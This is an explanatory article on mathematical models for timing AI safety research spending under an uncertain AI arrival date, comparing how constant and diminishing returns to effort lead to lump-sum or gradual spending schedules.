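# All at once or spread out: constant and diminishing returns in models of when to do AI safety research

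## Scheduling research when the deadline is unknown

AI safety research is the search for ways to build and control advanced AI systems without catastrophic harm. Much of it helps only if researchers finish before those systems arrive, and nobody knows when that will be. Funders therefore have to decide when to spend as well as how much. Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, economists and others have written mathematical models of this decision. In some models the best plan is to spend the whole budget at one date, while in others it is to spend part of it every year for decades. Much of this difference comes from whether the model assumes that twice the effort in a year yields twice the progress.

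### The planner's problem

Suppose a single planner has a sum of money $M(t)$ that earns a return $r$. At each moment the planner puts effort $x(t)$ into research, measured in money, labour or compute per unit of time. Effort adds to a knowledge stock $S(t)$, the useful research accumulated so far. AI arrives at an uncertain date, the deadline, after which further safety research no longer counts. The chance that things go well depends on the knowledge stock at the deadline, through a success function $Q(S)$.

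The closest published version comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). Their full model has around 40 adjustable inputs and divides spending between research and influence over AI developers. They also give a stripped-down system with research alone, which in these symbols is

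$$M' = rM - x, \qquad S' = x^{\eta}, \qquad \text{maximise } \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(S(t))\,dt.$$

A prime marks a rate of change. Money grows with interest and shrinks with spending, while knowledge grows with effort raised to the power $\eta$, the returns exponent. Progress is proportional to effort when $\eta = 1$ and less than proportional when $\eta$ is below 1. The integral sums the probability of success if AI arrives at time $t$ over all dates, weighted by $p(t)$, the probability density of arrival at that time.

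Two other quantities carry the same information as $p(t)$ and are easier to reason with. The survival probability $G(t)$ is the chance that the deadline has not arrived by time $t$. The arrival hazard $h(t)$ is the chance per year that it arrives at time $t$, given that it has not arrived before then. They are related by $p = hG$, and $G$ shrinks at the proportional rate $h$, so a constant hazard of 5% a year leaves a survival probability of about 60% after ten years.

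Published forecasts can be converted directly into these terms. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord takes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and breaks it down by US presidential term. The forecast is for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from that forecast.

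| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Survival probability at its end | Chance of arrival, given none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 72% | 28% |
| Next term | 35% | 37% | 49% |
| The term after that | 13% | 24% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | | |

Less than three years of the current term remained when Ord wrote, so the yearly hazards are roughly 11%, 15% and 10%. Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. That implies a hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, around 6% from then until the median date, and under 2% afterwards. In both forecasts the hazard rises and later falls, so the constant $h$ common in simple derivations is a simplifying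 assumption.

The word "hazard" has another meaning in this literature. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, defines it as the probability per month that a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. This catastrophe hazard measures danger while AI is advancing, and safety knowledge lowers it, whereas the arrival hazard measures only how soon the planner runs out of time. Gan's baseline also has no uncertainty about the arrival date. A laboratory at full speed reaches the most advanced stage of AI in 18 months. It can delay this by moving compute out of capability research, and halving that research's share cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. Cook and Corlouer, by contrast, assume the funder cannot control the arrival date. They concede that policy work might delay AI, but expect the funder to have too little power to delay it, especially if it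 would arrive early, to change the result much.

### Growing the money or beating the deadline

A dollar held back for a year becomes $1 + r$ dollars, but the chance that it will buy research in time shrinks by about $h$. Ord's forecast implies an average hazard of a little over 4% a year for the next five years, less than the 8.5% that Cook and Corlouer take as the historical return on US shares. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a hazard well above 8.5%. Two people who agree about everything except timelines can therefore disagree about whether saving is worthwhile.

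Ord had set out some of the considerations earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The earnings from an hour's work now, invested at a few percent a year, might pay for two hours of work in two or three decades. Waiting also brings better information about what to work on. Ord thought this benefit could be large, and found it plausible that specific research done when he was writing had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. In favour of working sooner, he cited the chance to correct course early and the fact that some research has to happen in stages.

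Large donors are now arguing about the same trade-off, with much bigger numbers. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation published by the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times. They also dispute that AGI is a hard deadline, since donors might be able to hire AI researchers during the period of rapid progress that follows. If so, $G(t)$ understates the value of late spending. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, cites MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give away 5% of the budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30 to 50% instead. Part of its case is that other donors hold AI shares too. If a billion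 dollars is half of all philanthropic funding this year, the same money grown tenfold may be a small fraction of a pool that has also grown. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out this problem because its planner controls the whole pool.

People can save money for later, but they can save a year of work only by earning money with it and hiring someone afterwards, or by spending it on recruitment and training. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point in its author's reply to a reader. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that researchers who can start at once plausibly do the most good by working on the possibility that AI arrives soon, while funders may do better to prepare for somewhat later dates, because a young field cannot quickly put tens of billions of dollars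 to good use.

### A two-year example

A small example shows how much the shape of the returns matters. A planner has a budget of 100 to divide between two years. Work done in year one is certain to count, but work done in year two counts with probability 0.8 because there is a 20% chance that the deadline falls in between. For now, savings earn nothing and the planner wants as much useful research as possible, so $Q$ is a straight line.

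Suppose first that progress is proportional to effort. Putting all the effort into year one gives 100 units of useful research, compared with an expected 80 units for year two. Any split gives an amount in between, so the best plan is to put all the effort into year one.

Now let progress in each year be the square root of that year's effort, $\eta = 0.5$. Spending all 100 in year one yields 10. The best split, about 61 to 39, yields $\sqrt{61} + 0.8\sqrt{39}$, or about 12.8. The planner now leaves nearly two-fifths of the budget exposed to the risk of missing the deadline, even though that risk has not changed.

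The reason is marginal value, the extra value from one more unit of spending. When a relationship is linear, every unit adds the same amount. A unit is always worth 1 in year one and 0.8 in year two, so the next unit is always better spent in year one, however much has already been spent there. When a relationship is concave, each unit adds less than the one before. Under the square-root rule, the first unit in a year adds 1 and the hundredth adds only 0.05. A planner about to spend that hundredth unit in year one could move it to an empty year two, where it would be worth 0.8. Moving more units raises the total value until the last unit is worth the same in both years, which happens with 61 units in year one and 39 in year two.

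The difference between the two planners is clearer when savings earn interest. The proportional planner then compares 1 with $0.8(1 + r)$, which are equal at $r = 25\%$, so this planner spends everything in year one at 24% and everything in year two at 26%. The same change in interest lowers the square-root planner's year-one spending only from 55.8 to 55.4.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay models proportional returns, assuming that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. It reports that in an earlier draft, where the only goal was to prevent extinction, the best plan under some conditions was to spend the entire budget at a single point in time. In the later version, money left over after AI arrives also has value, with each extra dollar worth less than the last, and the best plan never spends more than 5% a year.

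The same comparison of marginal values, made across many dates instead of two, gives the continuous-time results. The research schedule jumps between extremes when returns are constant and changes gradually when returns diminish within a period.

### Three things called diminishing returns

Writers use "diminishing returns" for at least three features of these models. The square root in the example represents only one of them, diminishing returns to effort within a period. If a hundred people working this year achieve less than ten times what ten people would, because they duplicate or obstruct one another's work, the shortfall is a parallelization penalty, and $\eta$ measures it. Ord wrote in 2014 that research that must go through a long series of stages may need to start early to avoid the falling returns from parallel labour. He said he was least certain of this factor, and noted that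 examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

Research can also slow down because researchers make the easy discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for later, however few people are working. Cook and Corlouer's full model has a separate exponent, $\alpha$, for this effect. If we ignore the decay of old research, the stock of knowledge grows as $S' = x^{\eta}S^{\alpha}$, where a negative $\alpha$ makes research harder as the stock grows and a positive $\alpha$ makes it easier. Cook guesses that $\alpha$ is zero, but his 90% interval runs from −1.5 to 1, so it could have either sign.

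The fact that discoveries get harder as research accumulates does not by itself make it less productive to do the research quickly. If $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = -1$, progress equals effort divided by the existing stock of research. Starting from nothing, the stock after a total effort $E$ is $\sqrt{2E}$, so a hundred researcher-years produce a stock of about 14, whether a hundred people work for one year or ten people work for ten. Cook and Corlouer discuss $\alpha$ under the heading of parallel versus serial research, which can be confusing because in their equation doubling this year's effort multiplies this year's progress by $2^{\eta}$, whatever $\alpha$ is. The heading still makes some sense, since a mature field may have more separate problems to divide among researchers.

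The remaining candidate is the success function, since extra knowledge may matter less once the planner has plenty. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when a problem's difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent. Going from $1 million to $10 million then helps as much as going from $10 million to $100 million, and the marginal value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent.

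Cotton-Barratt used this to argue for more attention to early arrival. If AI comes soon, less work will have gone into safety by then, so each extra unit of work matters more. He collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that, that the later problem would receive ten times the resources, and that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem. Multiplying these gives 3.3, and a result above 1 favours work aimed at early AI. A second model, in which present work mainly attracts future work, gives 0.66, which favours the later problem. Each median comes from between five and eight people, and Cotton-Barratt did not treat either result as conclusive.

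Cook and Corlouer's success function is S-shaped, so it flattens only in its upper half. In the lower half, each addition to the stock is worth more than the last, so the best plan can be to save up or to spend fast until the steep part is within reach.

The two-year budget also shows how a flattening success function differs from a parallelization penalty. If progress stays proportional to effort, and the square root applies to the total stock of progress at the deadline instead of to each year's work, then with no interest the best plan is again to spend everything in year one, which is worth 10. The 61–39 split is worth only about 9.6, because it leaves the planner with less progress if the deadline falls early and no more if it falls late.

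But with a high enough return on savings, this planner divides the money. At $r = 50\%$, the best plan spends a third of the budget in year one and invests the rest, whereas a planner with a straight-line $Q$ would invest all of it. The year-one spending insures against an early deadline. So a model can produce a gradual schedule even if a hundred researchers working side by side get exactly a hundred times as much done as one.

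## Why constant returns to effort push spending to extremes

### The whole budget goes to one date

Set the returns exponent to 1, so that $S' = x$, and let the chance of success rise in a straight line with the knowledge stock. A unit of research done at date $t$ then counts in full if the deadline falls after $t$, which has probability $G(t)$, and counts for nothing otherwise. Its value does not depend on how much other research happens in the same year, or on how much came before. The planner is therefore maximising

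$$\int_0^\infty G(t)\,x(t)\,dt,$$

the expected amount of research finished in time.

The money for this research earns interest until the planner spends it. One unit of today's money, left alone until date $t$, becomes $e^{rt}$ units and buys that much effort. So a unit of today's money spent at date $t$ is worth

$$W(t) = e^{rt}G(t).$$

Any schedule divides today's budget among dates, and its total value is the budget multiplied by a weighted average of $W$ over those dates. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so spending the whole budget on the date where $W$ peaks gives the highest possible total. Moving any of the budget to a date where $W$ is lower reduces that total.

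When $W$ peaks depends on its proportional growth rate, $r - h(t)$. It rises while the return on savings is above the arrival hazard and falls while the return is below it. With a constant hazard, $W = e^{(r-h)t}$. If $h$ is greater than $r$, the planner should spend everything today. If $h$ is less than $r$, the planner always gains by waiting longer, so no best plan exists. If the two are equal, every schedule that uses up the money is worth the same.

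At $r = 5\%$, then, a planner who puts the hazard at 5.1% a year spends the whole budget today, and a planner who puts it at 4.9% never spends anything. With a constant hazard the expected wait for AI is $1/h$, so these two planners expect AI in 19.6 and 20.4 years. Their plans are opposite even though their forecasts differ by less than ten months, and nobody can forecast AI that precisely at that distance. Over ordinary periods, though, the choice of plan has little effect on the expected amount of research. Delaying all spending by ten years raises it by 1% at the lower hazard and reduces it by 1% at the higher one.

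A rising hazard puts the best date for spending everything somewhere between the two extremes of now and never. Suppose $h = 0.02t$, so that the hazard rises from zero today to 10% a year in year 5, and suppose savings earn 10% a year. The hazard equals the return in year 5, so the planner should spend everything then. By that time each unit of money has grown to $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, and the chance that AI has still not arrived is $e^{-0.25}$, or 78%. Multiplying these gives $e^{0.25}$, so the plan is worth 1.28 times as much as spending everything now, despite a 22% chance that the money is never of any use. Spending everything in year 4 or year 6 is worth 1.27 times as much, so missing the best date by a year makes little difference.

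A hazard that rises and later falls is a bigger problem for the formula. In Ord's forecast, the hazard is above 5% a year only from the fourth year until 2038. If savings earn 5%, $W$ rises for three years, falls until 2038, and then rises for as long as the hazard stays below 5%, passing its earlier peak by the early 2040s. A planner who took the formula literally would spend nothing during the whole period in which Ord thinks AI is most likely to arrive.

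Even a small chance of very slow progress can have this effect. Suppose a planner is 99% confident that the hazard is 10% a year, which clearly favors spending now, and gives the remaining 1% to a world in which it is only 1% a year. Savings again earn 5%. After about 115 years, the money has grown more than 300-fold and there is still a 0.3% chance that AI has not arrived, so the product of the two is greater than 1, and it keeps growing from then on. This is an absurd reason to postpone safety research, and it arises because the three-hundredth unit of knowledge is just as useful as the first under a straight-line success function.

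### All or nothing under a cap

Nobody can turn an entire budget into research in an instant. The same difficulty arises in a "cake-eating" problem in Woodward's (2024) economics lecture notes, *Optimal control with constraints and MRAP problems*. A consumer has a fixed stock, enjoys each unit of consumption equally and discounts the future. The solution is to use up the stock at the starting moment, in an infinitely high and infinitely short spike of consumption. Woodward interprets this to mean that the consumer should consume as fast as possible. To define "as fast as possible" for research, suppose that effort can range from zero to a cap $\bar{x}$.

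The standard tool for such problems is the Hamiltonian, which adds up what the planner gains at each moment from current effort and from the change in the remaining money. It values money at a price $\lambda(t)$, the amount by which one more unit of money at date $t$ would improve the final result:

$$H = G(t)\,x + \lambda(t)\,(rM - x) = \lambda(t)\,rM + \big(G(t) - \lambda(t)\big)\,x.$$

A best plan must choose the effort that makes $H$ as large as possible at every moment. The price has to fall at the rate $r$, because a unit of money held today turns into more units later. So $\lambda(t) = \mu e^{-rt}$, where $\mu$ is the value of one more unit of today's money. Effort enters $H$ only through the last term, and it enters as a straight line, so all that matters is the sign of

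$$\sigma(t) = G(t) - \mu e^{-rt}.$$

When $\sigma$ is positive the planner spends at the cap, and when it is negative the planner spends nothing. Control theorists call $\sigma$ the switching function and the resulting plan a bang-bang schedule. Multiplying through by $e^{rt}$ shows that the planner spends at the cap whenever $W(t)$ is above the cutoff $\mu$. The size of the budget determines the cutoff, because the plan must use exactly the whole budget.

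In the rising-hazard example, with a budget of 100 and a spending cap of 41 a year, the planner waits until year 3, spends 41 a year until year 7, and stops. With a cap of 20, the spending runs from year 1 to year 9. With a cap of about 16, the planner starts immediately and spends the same amount every year for ten years. The same all-or-nothing rule produces all three schedules, including the level one. Level spending is therefore weak evidence that a planner expects diminishing returns, because a shortage of people to hire could produce it too.

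Woodward adapts another example, in which the schedule switches once, from a textbook by Kamien and Schwartz. An investor may consume the income from an asset but never the asset itself, and values total consumption up to a final date $T$. If the rate of return is $r$, the best plan is to reinvest all the income until $1/r$ years before the end, then consume all of it. With a 5% return and 30 years to go, the investor reinvests for ten years and consumes for twenty. Delaying the final date delays the switch by the same amount, so an investor with no final date would reinvest forever, like the planner whose hazard is below the return.

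### When linear effort leaves a reserve

Proportional progress does not always put the whole budget on one date. The extreme result needs the success function to be a straight line as well, and a probability cannot keep rising in a straight line. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* starts from a more natural assumption, that safety requires some amount of research and nobody knows how much. $Q(S)$ is then the chance that the required amount is no greater than $S$. A convenient form to work with is

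$$Q(S) = 1 - e^{-S}.$$

Without research, the chance of success is zero, and each additional unit of knowledge cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 63%. For now, we keep $S' = x$ and a constant hazard but drop the cap.

If the hazard is at or above the return, the planner still spends everything today. If it is below the return, the planner with a straight-line $Q$ would wait for ever, but this one does something more sensible:

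- hold back a reserve of $(r-h)/r$
- spend anything above the reserve at once
- from then on, spend only the interest.

To see where the reserve comes from, consider how the value of one more unit of research changes with the date at which the planner adds it. It falls at the rate $h$, because the deadline becomes more likely to have passed. It also falls at the rate $x$, because the knowledge stock is growing by $x$ a year and each unit of growth makes further knowledge less useful. Meanwhile, money set aside grows at the rate $r$. The planner has nothing to gain by moving a unit of spending earlier or later when these balance:

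$$h + x = r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = r - h.$$

Paying for $r - h$ a year indefinitely, out of interest at the rate $r$, takes a fund of $(r-h)/r$.

With $r = 8\%$ and $h = 4\%$, the reserve is 0.5. A planner with a budget of 2 spends 1.5 today and 0.04 a year afterwards, which gives an 88.8% chance of success. Spending the entire budget today gives 86.5%, and spending only the interest from the start gives 80%. A planner with a budget of 0.25, which is below the reserve, spends nothing for almost nine years while the fund doubles to 0.5, then starts spending the interest.

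The stretch of low, steady spending is a singular arc. For this problem the switching function compares the value of another unit of research with the price of the money it would take:

$$\sigma(t) = \int_t^\infty h e^{-hs}\,e^{-S(s)}\,ds \;-\; \mu e^{-rt}.$$

While the planner lives off the interest, $\sigma$ is zero. The Hamiltonian then does not depend on $x$, so maximising it does not determine how much to spend. The requirement that $\sigma$ stay at zero determines the amount, because only $x = r - h$ keeps it there.

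The same thing happens in problems that have nothing to do with money. If a car can turn only so sharply, its shortest route from one position and heading to another consists of turns at full lock and straight stretches. *Markov-Dubins Path via Optimal Control Theory* (2017) treats the turns as bang-bang control, with the steering at one of its two limits, and the straight stretches as singular arcs, along which the switching function is zero. *Singular arcs in the generalized Goddard's Problem*, which analyzes a classic problem about how best to use a rocket's thrust, proves that the best flight can also include singular arcs, during which the thrust is neither zero nor at its maximum.

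A singular arc can make a linear model's spending look gradual. After the initial lump, the planner in the example spends 8% of the remaining capital each year, which is within the 5% to 35% range that Cook and Corlouer recommend from a model with diminishing returns. The lump shows that the model is linear. It equals more than 37 years of the spending that follows it, and nothing in the model discourages the planner from doing all that research at once. With a cap of 0.5 a year, the planner instead spends at the cap for a little under four years, and effort then drops abruptly to 0.04.

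### Most rapid approach paths

Economists had worked out this kind of plan decades earlier. Michael Spence and David Starrett's *Most Rapid Approach Paths in Accumulation Problems* (1975) deals with a planner who controls a single stock $K$, such as a firm's capital. If the payoff at each moment has the form $A(K) + B(K)K'$, which is linear in the speed at which the stock changes, the best plan is to bring the stock to a steady level as quickly as possible, according to a 1985 survey by James Wilen that Woodward quotes.

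Woodward's example is a firm that buys capital at a cost $c$ per unit, sells its output at a price $p$, and loses capital to wear at a rate $b$. The firm's target is the level of capital at which one more unit would bring in $c(r+b)$ a year, just enough to cover wear and interest at a rate $r$. The firm puts all its revenue into new capital when it is below the target, and buys none when it is above, letting the excess wear out. It invests at an intermediate rate only when it has reached the target and is replacing what wears out.

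The safety funder behaves in the same way, with money in place of capital and the reserve as the target. The match is not exact, however. If we put the price $\mu$ on today's money, the funder is maximising

$$\int_0^\infty \Big[\,h e^{-ht}\,Q(S) - \mu e^{-rt}S'\,\Big]\,dt.$$

This is linear in $S'$, as the theorem requires, but it discounts the benefit at the rate $h$ and the cost at the rate $r$. The target for the knowledge stock therefore rises by $r - h$ every year.

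Hartl and Feichtinger (1987), in *A new sufficient condition for most rapid approach paths*, gave a counterexample showing that some earlier versions of the theorem were incomplete, and supplied an additional condition that guarantees the result. The reserve plan does not depend on any of these versions, because $Q$ bends downward everywhere and the rest of the funder's problem is linear, so a plan that passes the marginal test at every date must be the best one. This argument does not work for an S-shaped success function, which can produce more than one candidate target. Rapaport and Cartigny (2004), in *Turnpike theorems by a value function approach*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for heading to a given target in infinite-horizon problems of the linear type, including those with several candidate targets.

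Economists call a steady state a "turnpike" if the best long-run plans stay close to it for most of their length. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), a survey, notes that von Neumann and Ramsey both observed the pattern before it was named. Shell (1967), in *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics*, distinguished exact turnpike theorems, for linear objectives, from inexact ones, for curved objectives. The funder's reserve is an exact turnpike. The planner reaches it in one jump and never leaves, whereas a planner with diminishing returns to faster spending would approach it gradually.

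### Increasing returns and set-up costs

Proportional returns are the mildest assumption under which a planner concentrates effort. If doubling effort more than doubles progress, the planner has a reason to concentrate even without a deadline or interest. For example, if progress in a year is the square of that year's effort, a budget of 100 yields 10,000 units of progress when the planner spends it all in one year and 5,000 when the planner splits it equally between two. If progress were proportional to effort, the two plans would be equally good in the absence of interest and deadline risk.

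Under a cap, the result is again all or nothing. For any exponent above 1, the curve $x^\eta$ lies below the straight line between its values at zero and at the cap. For the same total spending, intermediate effort therefore achieves less than working at the cap part of the time and resting otherwise. The planner in the previous example would settle into steady, low spending, but a planner with increasing returns would alternate between spending at the cap and spending nothing.

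Set-up costs have a similar effect. Suppose a research programme costs 20 in each year it operates, whatever its size, and each further unit of spending buys one unit of progress. A budget of 100 then buys 80 units of progress if spent in one year, but only 60 if spread over two. A new laboratory or a large computing cluster might have costs like this. But a one-off cost, such as that of founding an institute that can then run for years, gives the planner much less reason to concentrate the research in a few years.

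Dixit, Mirrlees and Stern (1975), in *Optimum Saving with Economies of Scale*, studied a whole economy with this property. An investment of size $x$ permanently adds $g(x)$ to output, and the first small amount invested adds almost nothing, as when founding a new town. They proved that continuous investment is never optimal. The economy should save until it has accumulated enough, invest the entire sum at once, and start saving again, so output stays flat for a while and then jumps. Their planner invests many times because each investment produces income that pays for the next. A safety funder with a fixed endowment earns only interest, so it would spend in fewer lumps, perhaps only one.

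They also warn that passing the marginal test does not show that a plan is the best one when returns are increasing. Under the square rule, splitting spending equally between two years is the worst plan, yet it passes the test because one more unit of spending is worth the same in both years. When returns diminish, the same condition identifies the best plan. A funder who started from the equal split and adjusted spending in small steps, always towards the year with the higher marginal value, would stay there and never find the plan that is twice as good.

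### How far to trust a corner

A corner solution is primarily a result of how the model is built. When the objective is linear in effort, the best plan has to lie at a limit or along a singular arc, even if one limit is only slightly better than the other. Woodward ends his notes by warning students that linear functions are easy to work with but often lead to corner solutions that make little intuitive or economic sense. For example, the sudden change of plan between a hazard of 4.9% and one of 5.1% disappears when the success function is curved. At $r = 5\%$ and a budget of 2, a planner who believes the hazard is 4.9% then keeps back 0.02, and one who believes it is 5.1% keeps back nothing.

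The table compares the two success functions at a return of 8% and a budget of 2. The last column shows the chance of success under the curved function, where spending the whole budget today always gives 86.5%.

| Arrival hazard | Best plan if $Q$ is a straight line | Spent today if $Q = 1 - e^{-S}$ | Spent each year after | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait without end | 1.25 | 0.06 | 92.8% |
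| 4% | Wait without end | 1.50 | 0.04 | 88.8% |
| 6% | Wait without end | 1.75 | 0.02 | 87.0% |
| 8% | Any schedule | 2.00 | 0 | 86.5% |
| 10% | Spend everything today | 2.00 | 0 | 86.5% |

Waiting forever is a worse mistake than spending everything today, because a planner who never does any research has no chance of success. A planner who spends everything today loses 2.4 percentage points of success probability if the hazard is really 4%, and 6.4 points if it is really 2%. Misjudging the hazard also does fairly little harm to a plan between these extremes. Someone who plans for a hazard of 4% and meets one of 10% succeeds with probability 84.1%, compared with 86.5% under the best plan. So a funder who is unsure about timelines but confident in the rest of this model should probably lean towards spending early. That confidence is hard to justify, because the 86.5% figure assumes the whole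 budget can be turned into research overnight with no loss.

Someone who proposes an extreme schedule may still believe in diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a plan called "learn-then-replay", in which a laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research and then develops AI along the path it would have followed at full speed. The plan works because compute keeps growing during the wait. In Gan's scenario compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety. The same scenario has diminishing returns to the share of compute that goes into safety research. Gan uses the plan to show that a regulator could keep promises to limit both the monthly catastrophe hazard and the delay. To show this, the plan only has to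 satisfy both limits, so it need not be the best way to spread the research over time.

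## How diminishing returns within a period spread spending out

### From one date to every date

Suppose now that progress is $S' = x^{\eta}$, with the returns exponent $\eta$ somewhere between 0 and 1. Everything else stays as it was in the simplest linear model, including a chance of success that rises in a straight line with the knowledge stock. The planner wants to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty G(t)\,x(t)^{\eta}\,dt \quad\text{subject to}\quad \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}x(t)\,dt = M_0,$$

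where $M_0$ is today's budget.

One more unit of effort at date $t$ adds $\eta x^{\eta-1}$ units of knowledge, which have a chance $G(t)$ of being in time. It costs $e^{-rt}$ units of today's money. As in the two-year example, the best plan equalises marginal values, so a unit of today's money buys the same amount of useful research, $\mu$, at every date:

$$\eta\,x^{\eta-1}\,e^{rt}G(t) = \mu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t) \;\propto\; \big[e^{rt}G(t)\big]^{1/(1-\eta)}.$$

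The quantity in brackets is $W(t)$, and only its peak mattered under constant returns. With diminishing returns, the planner spends something at every date, and more at dates where $W$ is higher.

The power $1/(1-\eta)$ determines how much more the planner spends in a better year. If $W$ is 10% higher in one year than in another, the planner spends 15% more in that year at $\eta = 0.3$, 2.6 times as much at $\eta = 0.9$, and nearly 14,000 times as much at $\eta = 0.99$. The same rule produces the 61–39 split in the two-year example, where $W$ was 1 in year one and 0.8 in year two. Because $\eta$ was 0.5, the power was 2, and the ratio of spending was 1 to $0.8^2$, or 1 to 0.64.

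In the rising-hazard example, where the linear planner spends everything in year 5, diminishing returns turn the schedule into a bell curve centred on that year. At $\eta = 0.3$ the curve is wide, and the planner spends at 70% of the peak rate today. At $\eta = 0.9$ today's rate is 8% of the peak, and about two-thirds of all effort falls within 2.2 years of year 5. As $\eta$ approaches 1, the curve narrows towards a spike.

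### A fixed share of what is left

With a constant hazard, $W$ is an exponential, so spending grows or shrinks at a steady rate of $(r-h)/(1-\eta)$ a year. The budget then fixes the starting level, and the whole plan reduces to spending a constant fraction $k$ of the remaining money each year:

$$k = \frac{h-\eta r}{1-\eta} = r + \frac{h-r}{1-\eta}.$$

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the same rule for a household spending down its savings and uses it as a benchmark for philanthropists who fund a public good. His spenders discount the future because they are impatient, while the discounting here comes from the arrival hazard. His curvature parameter corresponds to $1-\eta$.

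With $r = 5\%$, $h = 10\%$ and $\eta = 0.3$ (Cook's guess for safety research), the planner spends $0.085/0.7$, or about 12%, of the remaining money each year. Interest replaces part of that, so the fund and the spending both shrink by about 7% a year. About half the fund is left after ten years, and by then there is a 63% chance that AI has arrived. In today's money, the planner should expect 45% of the budget to be unspent when AI arrives. The planner accepts this large expected loss to avoid crowding spending into a few years.

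At $\eta = 0.9$ the same planner spends at a rate of 55% a year and should expect to have 15% unspent. At $\eta = 0.99$ the rate is about 500% a year, so less than 1% of the fund is left after the first year. This is close to the linear planner's rule of spending everything now.

The second form of the formula shows why a higher exponent $\eta$ can either speed up spending or slow it down. A planner who spent exactly the interest would keep effort constant forever. The best plan differs from this by the gap between the hazard $h$ and the return $r$, multiplied by $1/(1-\eta)$. A higher $\eta$ increases this multiplier, so it speeds up spending when $h$ is above $r$ and slows it down when $h$ is below $r$. The table gives the share of remaining money to spend each year when savings earn 5%.

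| Returns exponent | Hazard 10% | Hazard 5% | Hazard 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.6% | 5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.1% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 21.7% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 5% | No best plan |

When Cook and Corlouer varied the exponent in their full model, weaker diminishing returns led to faster spending, which they called unsurprising. In the simple model, this happens only for people whose timelines are short relative to the return on their savings. In that model, someone with longer timelines should spend more slowly after coming to believe that researchers working at the same time barely reduce one another's productivity.

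Diminishing returns also remove the linear planner's sudden reversal at $h = r$. If savings earn 5% and $\eta = 0.3$, it is optimal to spend 5.1% of the fund a year when the hazard is 5.1%, and 4.9% when the hazard is 4.9%.

The formula can account for several complications through changes to $h$. Cook and Corlouer allow 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make safety work pointless. Adding that to a 10% hazard raises the spending rate at $\eta = 0.3$ from 12% to 15%. They also think funders lack the capacity to vet grants and have too few projects that can absorb large sums. Seeding new projects could ease these constraints over time, they think. If that made a given level of effort produce 3% more progress each year, the planner would subtract 3 points from the 10% hazard and spend just under 8%.

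The decay of old research leaves the best schedule unchanged as long as the hazard is constant and success is linear in knowledge. Cook guesses that research loses about 3% of its value a year. With a constant hazard, the expected wait until the deadline is the same from any date, so research loses the same expected fraction of its value, 23% in this case, whenever it is done.

### When waiting still has no end

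The formula gives a positive spending rate only if $h$ is greater than $\eta r$. Suppose the planner postpones an entire plan by a year. The fund grows by a factor $e^{r}$, so the planner can scale up every later year's effort by that factor, which multiplies the research by $e^{\eta r}$. The chance of still being in time is multiplied by $e^{-h}$. If $\eta r$ is larger than $h$, postponing always helps, however often the planner has already postponed. Trammell notes that there is then no best plan, because a lower positive spending rate always beats a higher one, but a rate of zero is the worst of all.

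This requirement is much weaker than the one under constant returns, where the hazard has to exceed the return. At $r = 5\%$ and $\eta = 0.3$, any constant hazard above 1.5% a year gives a sensible answer.

A parallelization penalty doesn't solve the problem of unlikely but very slow scenarios, however. When the hazard changes over time, its long-run level has to stay above $\eta r$ for a best plan to exist. The planner who gave a 1% chance to a world with a 1% hazard still has no best plan at $r = 5\%$ unless $\eta$ is below 0.2. The penalty limits how much research a huge fund can buy in one year, but the fund can keep growing and buy research for centuries. A success function that levels off is a better remedy.

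### The cost of the wrong exponent

Nobody knows $\eta$ precisely, so it matters how much a planner loses by getting it wrong. If a planner spends a constant fraction $k$ of the remaining money, whether or not it is the best fraction, the expected amount of research finished in time is

$$V(k) = M_0^{\eta}\,\frac{k^{\eta}}{h+\eta(k-r)}.$$

The numerator reflects faster work at the start. The denominator is the hazard plus the rate at which progress slows as the fund runs down. The next table compares other spending rates with the best one, again for $r = 5\%$ and $h = 10\%$.

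| Share of remaining money spent each year | Research achieved if $\eta = 0.3$, as % of the best | Research achieved if $\eta = 0.9$, as % of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 | 38 |
| 5% | 93 | 64 |
| 12.1% | 100 | 86 |
| 25% | 94 | 97 |
| 55% | 76 | 100 |
| 100% | 59 | 99 |

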